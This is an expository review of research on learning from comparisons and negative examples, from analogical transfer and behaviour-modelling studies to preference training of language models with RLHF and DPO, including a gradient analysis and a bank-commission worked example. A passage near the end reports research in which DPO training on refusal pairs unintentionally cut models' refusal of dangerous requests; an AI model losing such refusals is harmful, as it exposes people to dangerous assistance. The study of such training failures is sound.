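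In experiments by Gick and Holyoak in the early 1980s, people read about a general who cannot send his whole army down one road to a fortress, so he splits it into groups that arrive from all sides at once. They then tried to help a doctor destroy a tumour with rays that would harm healthy tissue at full strength. The doctor can use the same solution and aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions, but few people thought of this without a hint that the story was relevant. With the hint, most could work it out, so the difficulty was in noticing the connection. People who had compared two such stories beforehand did better (d = 0.65 in one experiment with 145 people).

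Gentner, Loewenstein and Thompson studied how comparing cases affects learning in business negotiation. One strategy they taught was the contingent contract, in which parties who disagree about the future agree on terms that depend on what happens. For instance, if a publisher expects a book to sell badly and its author expects it to sell well, they can agree on a small advance and a higher share of later sales. A learner reads two cases in which negotiators in different industries reach such an agreement, then faces a new dispute.

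In *Learning and Transfer*, Gentner, Loewenstein and Thompson (2003) found that people who compared two cases did markedly better than people who studied the same two cases separately. Alfieri and colleagues calculated the advantage as d = 0.58, with 64 people in each condition. In the next experiment, the rate of transfer rose with the amount of help people received in making the comparison. But comparison's average advantage over the other forms of study was only 0.07 in that experiment, so comparison without enough help may achieve little.

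The same three researchers obtained values of 0.74 in 1999, 0.91 in 2000 and 0.55 in a larger 2003 study of 516 people. Professional management consultants, who had far more experience than the students, also benefited (d = 0.51). Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009) call comparing analogous examples the best-established way to promote this kind of transfer.

Both cases in these experiments are good examples of the strategy. The learner never sees a failed negotiation with an explanation of what went wrong. The results therefore show that comparison can help without any negative example.

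Good examples alone still cannot show that a rule is too broad. A trainee at the bank might compare a retirement letter with a mortgage form when both disclose a commission. The trainee can conclude that the product and format do not matter, but not that the commission does.

### What 57 experiments found

Alfieri and colleagues combined 57 experiments on comparing cases, which included 336 tests of learning. People who compared cases did better than people who learned in some other way, by an average of d = 0.50 across the tests (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 0.56). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person who compared cases did better than about 69% of the others. The average effect across experiments was d = 0.60.

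The effect size depends on what the control group did. It was 0.92 when they studied only one of the cases, which also gave them less information, and 0.37 when they studied the same cases one after the other. The second design is the fairer test of comparing cases, because both groups see the same material, and it accounts for about 200 of the 336 tests.

Alfieri and colleagues examined 15 features of the experiments that might explain why some effects were larger than others. Four of them did so consistently:

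| Feature of the experiment | Average effect (d) |
|---|---|
| What learners looked for | Similarities 0.68; similarities and differences 0.28; differences only −0.19 |
| When they were told the principle | After comparing 1.18; never 0.47; before comparing 0.37 |
| What they learned | Perceptual content 0.72; concepts 0.54; procedures 0.40 |
| When they took the test | Immediately 0.57; later the same day 0.44; on another day 0.22 |

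In the first row, people who looked only for similarities gained more than twice as much as people who looked for both similarities and differences (0.68 versus 0.28). This comparison rests on more than 300 tests, and it counts against the view that noticing differences produces the gains. The negative figure for differences alone deserves little weight, since it comes from seven tests in a single experiment on solving equations.

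Still, this result may not mean that looking for similarities is better in general, because most of the experiments taught a single concept or procedure, and most of the tests did not require people to tell one concept from another. A test that asks people to apply the contingent contract in a new dispute measures whether they transfer the strategy, but not whether they also propose such a contract where it makes no sense, which is the kind of mistake that a contrast should prevent. Alfieri and colleagues also limit their recommendation, saying that looking only for similarities seems best when the cases illustrate the same concept.

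The classification of the experiments also blurs the contrast between the two theories. Schwartz and Bransford attribute the results of their three experiments to the differences that students noticed, but Alfieri and colleagues classify all three as searches for similarities. These experiments had some of the largest effects in the collection, but they don't explain the gap. With every test weighted equally, removing the 29 tests in which learners looked for similarities and then heard the principle would lower the average for similarities from 0.68 to about 0.59.

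Those 29 tests are also the only evidence for the second row of the table. Alfieri and colleagues say the tests all come from Schwartz and Bransford's paper, although their own list of experiments marks two other papers as partly using the same order. The later clown experiments, which are not in the meta-analysis, support the same conclusion. But Schwartz led those too, so the case for explaining the principle afterwards depends heavily on one group of researchers.

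All of these figures compare different experiments. The people who looked for similarities often differed in age from the people who looked for differences, studied different material, and took different tests. Alfieri and colleagues checked whether each pattern held after accounting for related features, and these four did. Many tests also came from the same participants, which violates an assumption of the statistical analysis and makes the results look more precise than they are.

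Publication bias may have inflated the overall effect somewhat. Effects averaged about 0.6 to 0.7 in journal experiments and 0.28 in the six experiments from conference proceedings. But it would take 2,795 unpublished experiments with no effect to make the overall benefit statistically insignificant.

### Pairs with a bad example in them

A few experiments are closer to pairwise training because one member of the pair is not an example of the concept. Gick and Paterson (1992) added near misses to the analogous cases people studied. According to Schwartz and colleagues, this improved both the general pattern people formed and their transfer to new problems. This study, which the meta-analysis does not include, is the most direct evidence from this period that adding a negative example to good ones can improve analogical transfer.

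The results are different when the second case has little to do with the first. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) had some people compare the story of the general with a similar one about a fire chief, while others compared one of these stories with an unrelated one about wine merchants, to control for the time and effort spent comparing. Across 24 tests of this kind, people who had two analogous cases did better by 0.82. This fits the elimination of rules, because a case that differs from a good example in everything rules out very little. Comparison with a poorly chosen negative can therefore look much worse than comparison of two positives, but that is little evidence about well-chosen negatives.

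Richland and McDonough (2010) came closest to pairing a preferred answer with a rejected one. Students learned when it is right to assume that two quantities grow in proportion, and those in the comparison condition saw one solution that used this assumption properly and one that did not. Alfieri and colleagues give an effect of 0.54 for one of the study's experiments, with a confidence interval from 0.06 to 1.01. The comparison condition had only 26 people, so the true benefit could be anything from negligible to large.

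### Varying one thing, then everything else

Variation theory, which the Swedish education researcher Ference Marton developed with colleagues, gives both difference and similarity a role in learning. It starts from the idea that people notice a feature only when it varies. A child who had only ever seen green things would have no use for the word "green". Similarly, the pigeons that heard a tone without interruption responded to other frequencies as if the frequency did not matter.

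Marton therefore recommends that a teacher first vary the critical feature and keep everything else the same. This step, which Marton calls contrast, draws attention to the feature. The teacher then keeps the critical feature the same and varies everything else. This second step, which Marton calls generalization, shows the learner that the other features don't matter.

The first step for the bank's adviser is a pair of retirement letters, one with a commission that it should disclose and one without. The second is a new situation, such as a mortgage form, that also has a commission but differs in every other respect. The pair is the near miss from the earlier count, which left four of the eight rules. The mortgage form eliminates three more, leaving only "disclose if there is a commission".

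Contrast alone would have produced rules that are too narrow, and generalization alone a rule that is too broad. The clown worksheet contains both kinds of variation. The number of clowns and the size of the bus change within each company while the density stays the same, and the density changes between companies.

Variation theory also suggests a way to interpret the meta-analysis. Two analogous cases, such as negotiations in different industries, provide the variation for Marton's second step. They should work well when learners already have a rough idea of what matters, or when the test only requires applying the concept more widely. A near miss should help most when the learner would otherwise fix on the wrong feature or apply the concept everywhere. None of the 57 experiments directly tested this prediction.

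Marton's theory and the meta-analysis disagree about whether to teach similarities or differences first. Alfieri and colleagues advise teachers to begin with similarities. To teach how plants differ from fungi, they suggest first asking what a cactus and yeast have in common, because students who match up the two will notice the differences along the way. They did not test this order against Marton's. The order makes no difference to a program that simply eliminates rules, since the same three examples always leave the same rule. It can matter only for a learner whose attention to one example depends on the examples before it, and whether language models learn this way is a separate question.

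### How far the transfer went

Alfieri and colleagues call a test near transfer if people can use what they learned without changing it, even if the new problem looks quite different. In far transfer, they have to adapt it, for example by solving an equation for a different variable. Under this definition, a person who uses a contingent contract in a new industry has shown only near transfer.

Comparison helped by 0.52 on near tests and 0.34 on far ones. In mathematics, the benefit was larger on far tests (0.41) than on near ones (0.18). But only 48 of the 336 tests measured far transfer, and 32 of these were in mathematics. If comparison mainly helped people form abstract patterns, the benefit should be larger on far tests in every subject. If it only helped them understand the particular cases better, there should be no benefit on far tests. Alfieri and colleagues conclude that the results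 support neither view.

The tests in the best-known experiments were also closer to the lessons than the word "far" suggests. The change from clowns on a bus to people on a trampoline was a large change of subject, and three weeks is a long delay for this research, but the students were still at school, working out a quantity from drawings on a worksheet. In Schwartz and Bransford's first two experiments, the task of predicting results was new, but the hypothetical experiment, on washing clothes, came from the same 1972 paper as one of the two sets of cases the students had studied.

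The negotiation experiments went further by testing transfer from reading to acting, a change like going from answering a customer's question to trading on the customer's behalf. In a 2004 experiment by Gentner, Loewenstein and Thompson, people learned from written cases and then negotiated face to face, and the researchers counted the pairs who agreed on a contingent contract. The average effect, which also includes written measures, was 0.51.

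In a later experiment, *Contrasting Cases Enhance Transfer of Physics Knowledge from an Engineering Design Task*, Chase, Malkiewich and Kumar (2018) compared contrasting cases with single cases and found a clear limit. They asked 63 graduate students to build a Lego structure that extended 10.5 inches past the edge of a table without falling. Its balance point depends on both the weight of the bricks and their distance from the edge, but people can often succeed at such tasks by trial and error.

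Between attempts, one group examined two sets of four ready-made structures that differed in these features. A second group examined only the best structure from each set, and a third got extra time to build. All three groups later read the same explanation of the physics. The group with contrasting cases did better than the other two on near questions, such as how two ducks of equal weight could make a see-saw tip. On far questions, such as how a sculpture that seems to defy gravity stays up, the three groups did not differ significantly.

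The experiment lasted an hour and had only about 20 people per group, so it could have missed a modest benefit. But Chase and colleagues also used the students' notes to judge how well each of them had noticed that weight and distance work together, which is the step that is supposed to connect contrasting cases to transfer. Students who noticed it did better on the far questions, whichever group they were in. Those who had compared contrasting cases were no more likely to notice it than those who had seen only the best cases.

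## Showing people the wrong way: skills training since 1992

Most of the students in these experiments had to solve a problem or predict a result. Workplace skills training comes closer to teaching a disposition, because it aims to change how people behave. In a common method called behaviour modelling, trainees learn a few principles, watch someone apply them, practise, and receive feedback. Trainers traditionally show only good performances (positive models), much as imitation training for language models uses only good answers, but some trainers also show bad performances (negative models).

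### Assertiveness, with and without bad examples

Baldwin's 1988 dissertation, *Effects of Stimulus Variability on Trainee Outcomes*, tested whether negative models help people learn assertive communication, which means stating one's wishes and opinions directly without threatening anyone. It was the basis for a well-known 1992 journal article.

The 72 management students in the experiment learned six principles and then watched four videos. In one scenario, a young man called Scott asks a car dealer to redo a poor brake repair. In the other, he refuses to lend a friend his car. Baldwin filmed a good and a bad version of each scenario and randomly assigned 18 students to each of four programmes:

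- the good repair video, four times
- the good versions of both scenarios, twice each
- the good and bad versions of the repair scenario, twice each
- the good and bad versions of both scenarios, once each

Every student therefore watched four performances, but those who saw negative models watched only two good ones. In an earlier experiment with counsellors (Alssid and Hutchison, 1977), positive models alone had worked better, but the people who saw only positive models also saw more relevant material.

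Right after the training, Baldwin's students took a written test and tried to reproduce Scott's good performance in the repair scene as closely as they could. Four weeks later, they acted out a new situation on camera. Baldwin then told them the study was over and asked them to stop by a friend's office down the hall. The friend followed a script and pressed each student to buy three magazine subscriptions for $72.50, while a hidden recorder captured the student's replies. The raters did not know which videos each student had seen.

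| Test | Time after training | Result for students who also saw negative models |
|---|---|---|
| Written test of the principles | None | No significant difference |
| Reproducing the good repair scene | None | Worse |
| New role play on camera | Four weeks | No significant difference |
| Secretly recorded sales pitch | Four weeks | Better |

Both significant differences were large. The negative models lowered reproduction scores by about 1.2 standard deviations and raised sales pitch scores by about 1.0.

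Both of the later tests put students in a new situation, but mixed models helped only in the sales pitch. This only partly fits the common summary of the experiment, that positive models are better for reproducing a behaviour and mixed models for generalizing it. Baldwin suggests that in the role play the camera may have made students nervous, or that they may have tried less hard because they had no money to lose. Another possibility is that students knew they were supposed to be assertive in the role play but had to recognize this themselves in the sales pitch. If so, negative models may mainly help people notice when to use a skill.

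Students who watched Scott succeed in two situations resisted the sales pitch no better than students who watched him succeed in one, so a second positive example did not have the same effect as the negative models.

Baldwin called his comparison of positive and mixed models exploratory. In his planned analysis, he grouped the programmes by how varied their videos were and found that the most varied programme, which included negative models, led to better results in the sales pitch. The sales pitch measured whether assertiveness spread, but he did not test whether the students also became assertive where they should not, for example by refusing a reasonable request.

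### What 117 studies found

In 2005, Paul Taylor, Darlene Russ-Eft and Daniel Chan published a meta-analysis of 117 studies of behaviour modelling. According to ScienceForWork's *Training*, a summary for managers, the studies had more than 4,200 participants in total and mostly took place in workplaces. QIC-WD's *Behavior Modeling Training* (2021), a summary for child welfare agencies, describes the effects as large on knowledge and skills but modest on behaviour at work.

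The meta-analysis supports Baldwin's main result. Mixed models made it harder for trainees to learn the principles but improved transfer to the job. QIC-WD therefore recommends showing both good and bad behaviour for skills that people must adapt to different situations, such as dealing with colleagues. It recommends showing only the correct behaviour when trainees must copy a procedure exactly, as in some technical training.

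This evidence is weaker than a large randomized experiment would be, because it compares different training programmes. Transfer was also better when trainees wrote their own practice scenarios, when they set goals for using the skill, and when their supervisors took the same training. If programmes with negative models were more likely to have these features, some of the apparent benefit of those models may come from the features instead.

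### Do people copy the bad example?

The obvious objection to negative models is that trainees may learn the wrong behaviour. The psychologist Albert Bandura, whose theory of learning by observation is the basis of behaviour modelling, thought that training should spare learners errors and guide them to correct performance. In *When Wrong is Alright*, a 1987 report on research at the training company Zenger-Miller, Russ-Eft and Zucchelli write that professional trainers worried that negative models might confuse people, or that people might copy only the bad behaviour.

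Russ-Eft and Zucchelli taught 20 working adults to listen and resolve disagreements, showing them either two positive models or a negative model followed by a positive one. Both groups recalled the key behaviours and used them in role plays about equally well, including a week later. With only 20 people, the experiment could have missed a moderate harm or benefit. Its role plays were also more like Baldwin's on-camera test, where negative models made no difference, than his sales pitch.

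In academic studies that the company supported, negative examples did not replace a demonstration of what to do. People who saw two negative models and no positive one could neither recall nor perform the key behaviours well.

Baldwin's results give the objection some support, since students who saw negative models were worse at reproducing the good performance. But they had seen half as many good performances, which could explain the difference even if they copied nothing from the bad ones. The raters counted how many of 12 assertive responses each student gave, so a low score does not show whether the student copied Scott's mistakes or left something out. The written test showed no sign that the bad videos had confused students about the principles.

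The videos also made it clear which behaviour to avoid. In a pilot test, viewers could easily tell the good performances from the bad ones and saw that Scott's bad performances led to bad results. Imitation training gives a language model no such signal. If the bank's example answers included a letter that hides the bank's commission, the model would learn to write similar letters.

Seeing a bad performance may be especially useful when it resembles what trainees already do. Baldwin argues that people may first have to recognize that their habits don't work. His pilot group handled such situations poorly even after reading the principles, so Scott's mistakes may have been familiar. For a language model, the closest equivalent is a rejected answer it wrote itself.

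The best order for showing positive and negative models is unclear. Russ-Eft and Zucchelli recommend showing the negative model first, partly because people's recall did not improve when the negative model came second. Baldwin always showed the good version of a scenario before the bad one and still found a benefit four weeks later.

### Wrong solutions in mathematics

Mathematics teachers use a similar method when they show students an incorrect worked example, a written solution that contains an error. Große and Renkl (2007) taught probability with either correct solutions alone or a mixture of correct and incorrect ones. The mixture improved far transfer for learners who already knew a lot about the subject, while learners who knew little did better with correct solutions alone. Marking the errors helped only the less knowledgeable learners.

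This pattern fits the idea of a near miss, because a wrong solution can show which step matters only if the learner can find the error. Tsovaltzi (2009) points out that Große and Renkl gave learners no help with the wrong solutions, and argues that students need it because they are not used to learning from errors.

Durkin and Rittle-Johnson (2012) came closer to comparing pairwise training with imitation. They taught 74 fourth and fifth graders about the size of decimal numbers. Some pupils compared a correct solution with an incorrect one, while others compared two correct solutions. The pupils who saw incorrect solutions learned more correct procedures and remembered the concepts better. Unlike in Große and Renkl's work, the benefit did not depend on pupils' prior knowledge. Seeing the correct solution beside the incorrect one may have made the error easier to find.

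A larger experiment, *To Err Is Human, to Explain and Correct Is Divine*, had more than 100 students in each group. Students who worked with interactive examples of errors did significantly better on a delayed test than students who solved problems and were told whether their answers were correct. The experiment didn't test whether wrong examples are better than right ones, because the comparison group solved problems instead of studying correct examples.

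### Learning from one's own mistakes

In error management training, trainees make the mistakes themselves. The trainer explains the basics of a computer program, sets difficult tasks and gives little further help. Trainees are told that errors are useful and that they should learn from them. The method resembles reinforcement learning in that trainees learn from their own mistakes.

Keith and Frese, in *Effectiveness of Error Management Training*, a meta-analysis from 2008, combined 24 studies with 2,183 participants. Error management training led to better performance than other methods, by an average of d = 0.44 (90% confidence interval 0.27 to 0.61). This is slightly below the average benefit that Alfieri and colleagues found for comparing cases. The benefit depended on what the researchers measured and what they compared the method with:

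| Comparison | Average effect (d) |
|---|---|
| When researchers measured performance | During training −0.15; in a separate test afterwards 0.56 |
| What the test required | A familiar kind of solution 0.20; a new solution 0.80 |
| Whether the task made errors obvious | Yes 0.56; no 0.19 |
| What the other group did | Followed step-by-step instructions 0.58; explored without encouragement to make errors 0.19 |

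The method helped most when people had to adapt what they had learned to a new kind of problem. The studies behind this result averaged 49 people each, compared with 127 in the studies that tested familiar solutions. Small studies often overestimate effects, but publication bias is less of a concern here than usual because Keith and Frese included 11 unpublished studies.

People can learn from an error only if they notice it. Someone using a word processor can see immediately that a table is in the wrong place, but someone searching a database may not know which relevant articles the search missed. In one database study, people who received guidance and immediate correction did better than the error management group by 0.73. Across all the studies, the difference between clear and unclear feedback was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.08).

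The last row of the table suggests that errors don't explain the whole benefit. Step-by-step instructions prevent most errors, but they also leave trainees little to work out for themselves. Trainees who explore freely make errors too, so the 0.19 mainly measures the effect of encouraging trainees to see errors as useful. Keith and Frese's earlier experiment suggests that the training works partly by teaching people to control their frustration and to plan and check their work. Pairwise training of a language model has no obvious counterpart to controlling frustration.

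Another explanation is that any difficulty during practice can improve later performance. In a 1979 experiment by Shea and Morgan, people who practised three movements in random order did worse during training than people who practised one movement at a time, but better on a later test. Negative examples might also help by making people think harder, rather than by showing them what to avoid. Baldwin's experiment is some evidence against this explanation, because watching two good scenarios also made it slightly harder to reproduce Scott's performance but did not help students resist the sales pitch.

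Keith and Frese also describe an experiment by Joung, Hesketh and Neal (2006), who trained firefighters with stories based on real incidents. In some stories the officer in charge made mistakes, such as underestimating the equipment needed, while in others everything went well. Firefighters who had read about mistakes later identified more problems in new stories. But the test resembled their training, and finding a mistake in a story is easier than avoiding one at a fire.

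### How little is known about behaviour at work

None of the 24 studies of error management training measured performance on the job. Twenty-one taught people to use software or search databases, and the other three used decision tasks on a computer. Baldwin tested his trainees with a sales pitch outside the training, but they were students and he never observed them at work. The mathematics experiments tested schoolwork.

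Training research in general measures learning more often than behaviour at work. Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (2003), in *Effectiveness of Training in Organizations*, found 234 effects on learning, 122 on behaviour and only 26 on results such as productivity. The average effects were almost the same, at 0.63, 0.62 and 0.62, but they come from different sets of studies, so they don't show that people use at work whatever they learn. Grossman (2011) reports that effects shrank substantially when Arthur and colleagues compared what trainees learned with how they later behaved at work.

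People can learn from behaviour modelling without changing what they do. Russell, Wexley and Hunter (1984) gave 22 supervisors six modules of behaviour modelling training and compared them with 22 who received none. The trained supervisors liked the programme and learned from it, but their behaviour on the job and their results did not improve. Almost all the evidence on how negative models affect behaviour at work comes from the comparison of programmes in the 2005 meta-analysis.

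## How a rejected answer changes a language model, 2017 to 2024

Researchers first trained AI systems on human comparisons because people can often recognize good behaviour that they can't demonstrate. A person would struggle to show a simulated robot with an inhuman body how to do a backflip, but can easily say which of two attempts looks more like one. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of video clips lasting one or two seconds and asked which was better. They trained a reward model to predict these choices, then used reinforcement learning to train the robot to score well on that model. About an hour of human feedback was enough to teach it new behaviours such as the backflip.

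*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the idea to OpenAI's language model GPT-3. Contractors wrote good answers for the model to imitate. They then ranked the model's own answers, and the researchers used the rankings to train a reward model for reinforcement learning. This sequence is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The contractors preferred the resulting model with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. The new model could also follow instructions about computer code and some in other languages, although both were very rare in its fine-tuning data. Ouyang and colleagues compared it on these tasks only with the original GPT-3, so imitation alone might have produced the same apparent far transfer.

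DPO made this kind of training much simpler in 2023. When Rafailov and colleagues trained a model to summarize Reddit posts, imitating only the preferred summaries barely improved on the starting SFT model. DPO's summaries, however, beat human-written ones about 61% of the time, with GPT-4 as the judge. In *Automatic Pair Construction for Contrastive Post-training*, Xu, Rosset and colleagues (2024) likewise found that DPO brought a large improvement after further imitation had stopped helping.

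### The view in 2023

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) tested transfer directly in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They concluded, in line with the view of the time, that RLHF generalizes better than SFT but makes a model's answers less varied. They trained 7-billion-parameter models to summarize Reddit posts, then had them summarize news articles. They also took instruction-following models trained by others and gave them sequences of instructions that built on each other. GPT-4 judged the answers, and RLHF beat SFT on both the familiar and the unfamiliar tasks.

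However, a model that performs better everywhere has not necessarily generalized better. Both methods lost similar amounts of quality on news articles. RLHF lost clearly less only on the sequences of instructions, which were the hardest change. Kirk and colleagues call the results mixed after accounting for performance on the familiar tasks.

In a third method, the SFT model wrote 16 answers and the reward model picked the best. This beat SFT on every test and beat RLHF at summarizing, without further training the language model. Part of the advantage over SFT therefore came from the reward model's ability to recognize good answers. Comparing RLHF with SFT also can't isolate the effect of negative examples, because RLHF started from the SFT model and used additional human judgments.

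The loss of variety was large among repeated summaries of the same post. Kirk and colleagues tried to restore variety by keeping the RLHF model closer to the SFT model, but this made the summaries worse and less varied.

### What one training step does

A simplified model of training shows what a rejected answer can add. Suppose that a list of numbers φ(y) describes the features of each answer y, such as its length, and that training changes only a list of weights w, one for each feature. In a log-linear model, the probability of an answer is

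π(y | x) = exp(w · φ(y)) / Σ exp(w · φ(y′))

where w · φ(y) means multiplying each feature by its weight and adding the results, and the sum runs over all possible answers y′. Taking logarithms gives

log π(y | x) = w · φ(y) − log Σ exp(w · φ(y′))

To find the direction in which a training step moves the weights, we differentiate with respect to w. The first term gives φ(y). The second gives the average features of all possible answers, each counted according to its probability. Calling this average φ̄, imitation of a good answer moves the weights along

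φ(y⁺) − φ̄

Imitation raises the weight of a feature if the good answer has more of it than the model's current answers have on average. Those current answers therefore serve as implicit negative examples.

For DPO, let m be the margin, which is β times the bracket in the DPO loss. The loss is −log σ(m), and its derivative with respect to m is −σ(−m). The reference model is frozen, so its terms disappear. The average φ̄ appears once for each answer, with opposite signs, and cancels. DPO therefore moves the weights along

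β σ(−m) [ φ(y⁺) − φ(y⁻) ]

The factor in front is always positive. It is larger when the model ranks the two answers in the wrong order, and it shrinks as the margin grows. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model's text can degenerate without this weighting. The part in brackets shows that the rejected answer cancels anything the two answers share.

### The commission example

Suppose each of the bank adviser's answers has three features, recording whether it discloses the commission, is polite and is long. The good answer meets all three, so its features are (1, 1, 1). The model's answers average (0.2, 0.9, 0.4), meaning that 20% disclose the commission, 90% are polite and 40% are long. With β = 0.1 and a margin of zero, the factor in front of the DPO bracket is 0.1 × ½ = 0.05.

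| Training step | Disclosure | Politeness | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| DPO, rejected answer polite and long (0, 1, 1) | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| DPO, rejected answer polite and short (0, 1, 0) | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |

Developers choose the step size separately for each method, so the proportions within a row matter more than the differences between rows. Imitation teaches the model to write longer answers almost as strongly as it teaches disclosure. DPO teaches only disclosure when the rejected answer is long, making it a near miss. When the rejected answer is short, DPO teaches length as strongly as disclosure, and later researchers developed several remedies for this error.

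Because of these differences, a badly chosen negative can transfer worse than imitation. For example, a form might let the adviser either disclose the commission briefly or write at length without disclosing it. The imitation step adds 0.8 to the score of the brief disclosure and 0.6 to that of the long evasion. The near miss adds 0.05 to the disclosure and nothing to the evasion. The short rejected answer adds 0.05 to both, so it doesn't help the model choose between them.

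Pairs of answers about retirement funds can't teach the adviser to keep quiet when there is no commission. We can split disclosure into two features, mentioning any commission and mentioning one that exists. The near-miss pair raises both equally. A second pair, in which the rejected answer invents a commission for a savings account, lowers only the first. Together, the two pairs raise only the second feature, by 0.05, matching the rule the bank wants.

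Training a model to imitate a good savings answer also discourages it from inventing commissions, but only in proportion to how often it already does so. If it invents them 1% of the time, the push is −0.01, compared with +0.8 toward mentioning a commission in the retirement example. A rejected answer can correct the error while it is still rare, when imitation has little effect on it.

The bank gets these effects only by choosing rejected answers that share the good answer's irrelevant features or contain a rare mistake. If it picked them at random from the model's own answers, their average features would be φ̄, and the first DPO steps would point on average in the same direction as imitation.

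### From the simplified model to real ones

In a real language model, the features change during training. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses a similar simplification with fixed features and reports that several of the effects it predicts also appear when researchers fine-tune real models. The cancellation is exact for words before the first difference between the two answers, because the model gives them the same probability in both. A sentence that appears in both answers after that point follows different text in each, so it cancels only in part.

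Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, separately measured the two halves of the DPO step in real models, which are raising the probability of preferred answers and lowering that of rejected ones. At points before the end of training, they calculated whether each half moved the model towards the fully trained model's answers to new prompts.

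On new prompts from the same source as the training data, most of the model's movement towards its final behaviour came from raising the probability of the preferred answers. On prompts from another collection of requests for help, this was true only early in training. Later, lowering the probability of the rejected answers moved the model towards its final behaviour. Wang and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why DPO generalizes better than imitation in some studies. But the final behaviour is whatever the trained model writes, good or bad, so the measurement doesn't show that the rejected answers improved it. The new prompts were also similar enough to the training prompts to count as near transfer.

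### When the preferred answer becomes less likely

DPO can lower its loss while making the preferred answer less likely, as long as the rejected answer's probability falls faster. Lambert notes in *Lecture 6* of a course on training from human feedback that this can happen in a real run with a small Olmo model. Razin, Malladi and colleagues call it likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024). It is harmless if the lost probability moves to equally good answers, but the probability can also move to answers that mean the opposite of the preferred one.

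Razin and colleagues produced the harmful kind with a single prompt that asked models whether they agreed with a statement. They trained the models to prefer "No" to "Never". In OLMo-1B, the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to a low of 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words whose probability rose most.

A log-linear model with one feature is enough to show how this can happen. Suppose the feature measures denial, with a value of 1 for "Never", 0.8 for "No" and 0 for "Yes". The pair differs by 0.8 − 1 = −0.2, so DPO lowers the weight of denial. If the model says "No" 85% of the time, "Yes" 10% and "Never" 5%, its average denial is 0.73. For a small step, the log-probability of each word changes in proportion to its distance from this average, multiplied by −0.2:

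| Word | Change in log-probability |
|---|---|
| Yes | +0.146 |
| No | −0.014 |
| Never | −0.054 |

"No" has gained on "Never", as the training required, but both have lost probability to "Yes".

The same thing happened when Razin and colleagues used DPO to train models to refuse dangerous requests. They had each model write two answers to every request and labeled refusals as better than other answers. The models were already fairly cautious, so both answers were refusals in over 70% of the pairs, and another model picked the better one. After training, Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused 33.4% of the requests, down from 74.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. The researchers were not trying to make the models more helpful, so the drop was a failure of the training.

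To predict which pairs cause displacement, Razin and colleagues compared the model's internal representations of the two answers. If H⁺ and H⁻ are the sums of the vectors that the model computes along the preferred and the rejected answer, their score is

H⁺ · H⁻ − H⁺ · H⁺

A higher score means that the model represents the two answers as more similar. When the researchers trained on different sets of 512 pairs, sets with higher scores always caused more displacement. The number of characters that differed between the answers did not predict displacement. Training on only the 5% of refusal pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the drop in refusals. Adding an imitation term to the DPO loss also prevented the drop, but raised refusals less.

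If training only lowers the probability of one answer, most of the lost probability goes to whichever answer was already most likely. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) links this squeezing effect to unexpected results when DPO trains a model on answers it did not generate. An adviser that usually omits the commission might therefore become more likely to omit it after training against some other, unusual mistake. In the log-linear model, raising the preferred answer at the same time removes this effect, but in a real model it may remain.

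### Pairs that differ in little

Using near misses as rejected answers seems to conflict with Razin and colleagues' advice to use clearly distinct pairs. The strongest evidence for similar pairs comes from *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, by D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues. In their method, CLAIR, Llama-3-8B-Instruct writes an answer, which becomes the rejected one. GPT-4 Turbo, a stronger model, then revises it while keeping most of the text, and the revision becomes the preferred answer. For comparison, they also created pairs in which GPT-4 Turbo instead wrote a new answer to the same prompt.

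They trained Llama on 32,000 pairs of each kind, using imitation, DPO and APO-zero. APO-zero, their own pairwise method, explicitly raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The table gives the best gain among 18 stages of training, measured in percentage points on two versions of a test of knowledge and reasoning.

| Preferred answers and method | June 2024 test | August 2024 test |
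|---|---|---|
| Revisions, imitation | +0.95 | +2.70 |
| Revisions, DPO | +0.55 | +5.05 |
| Revisions, APO-zero | +7.65 | +5.95 |
| Fresh answers, imitation | +2.45 | +5.05 |
| Fresh answers, DPO | −5.00 | −3.10 |
| Fresh answers, APO-zero | −1.70 | −4.85 |

Both pairwise methods did much better with revisions, while imitation did better with fresh answers. The gradients can explain this pattern. A fresh answer differs from the rejected one in many irrelevant ways, and pairwise training reinforces all of those differences. Imitation never uses the rejected answer, so it gains nothing from a closer match. The stronger model's help can't explain the pattern, because that model wrote or revised the preferred answers in both sets.

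The results are less clear about whether pairs beat imitation. The best pairwise result led the best imitation result by 5.2 points on the June test but by only 0.9 on the August one. On a third test, in which another model compares the answers, imitating the fresh answers scored 6.99 points, against 5.08 for APO-zero with revisions. None of the tests measured a disposition. GPT-4 Turbo improved clarity, correctness and engagement at once and changed about 1,100 characters per answer, so its revisions were not near misses in Winston's sense.

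The two teams' advice may be compatible, because they measured different kinds of similarity. A model can represent two refusals similarly even when they share hardly any words. A letter that says "we earn 1% on this sale" and one that says "we earn nothing on this sale" share almost all their words but differ in the one respect that matters. The ideal pair would then have similar wording but very different meanings, though neither team tested this directly. The gap between DPO and APO-zero on the June test also fits likelihood displacement, since APO-zero doesn't allow the preferred answer's probability to fall along with that of the rejected one.

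### A trait that pairs failed to teach

Pairwise training can also fail to produce the desired behaviour at all. Researchers recently tried to use DPO to make a model from the Qwen family talk like a pirate. Every preferred answer was in pirate speech and every rejected answer was in ordinary English. The model didn't talk like a pirate, and longer training and a higher learning rate did not solve the problem. The researchers concluded that they could instil a wider range of traits with imitation.

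The DPO loss may explain this. Any long answer has a tiny probability, and a pirate answer's is especially small in a model that normally writes plain English. Suppose training raises the pirate answer's probability from 10⁻⁶⁰ to 10⁻⁵⁰ and lowers the ordinary answer's from 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻³⁰. With β = 0.1, the margin is now 4.6 and the loss has dropped from 0.69 to 0.01, so further training would change the model very little. Yet the model will almost never write the pirate answer. Imitation training would continue to raise that answer's probability, because the imitation loss would still be 115.

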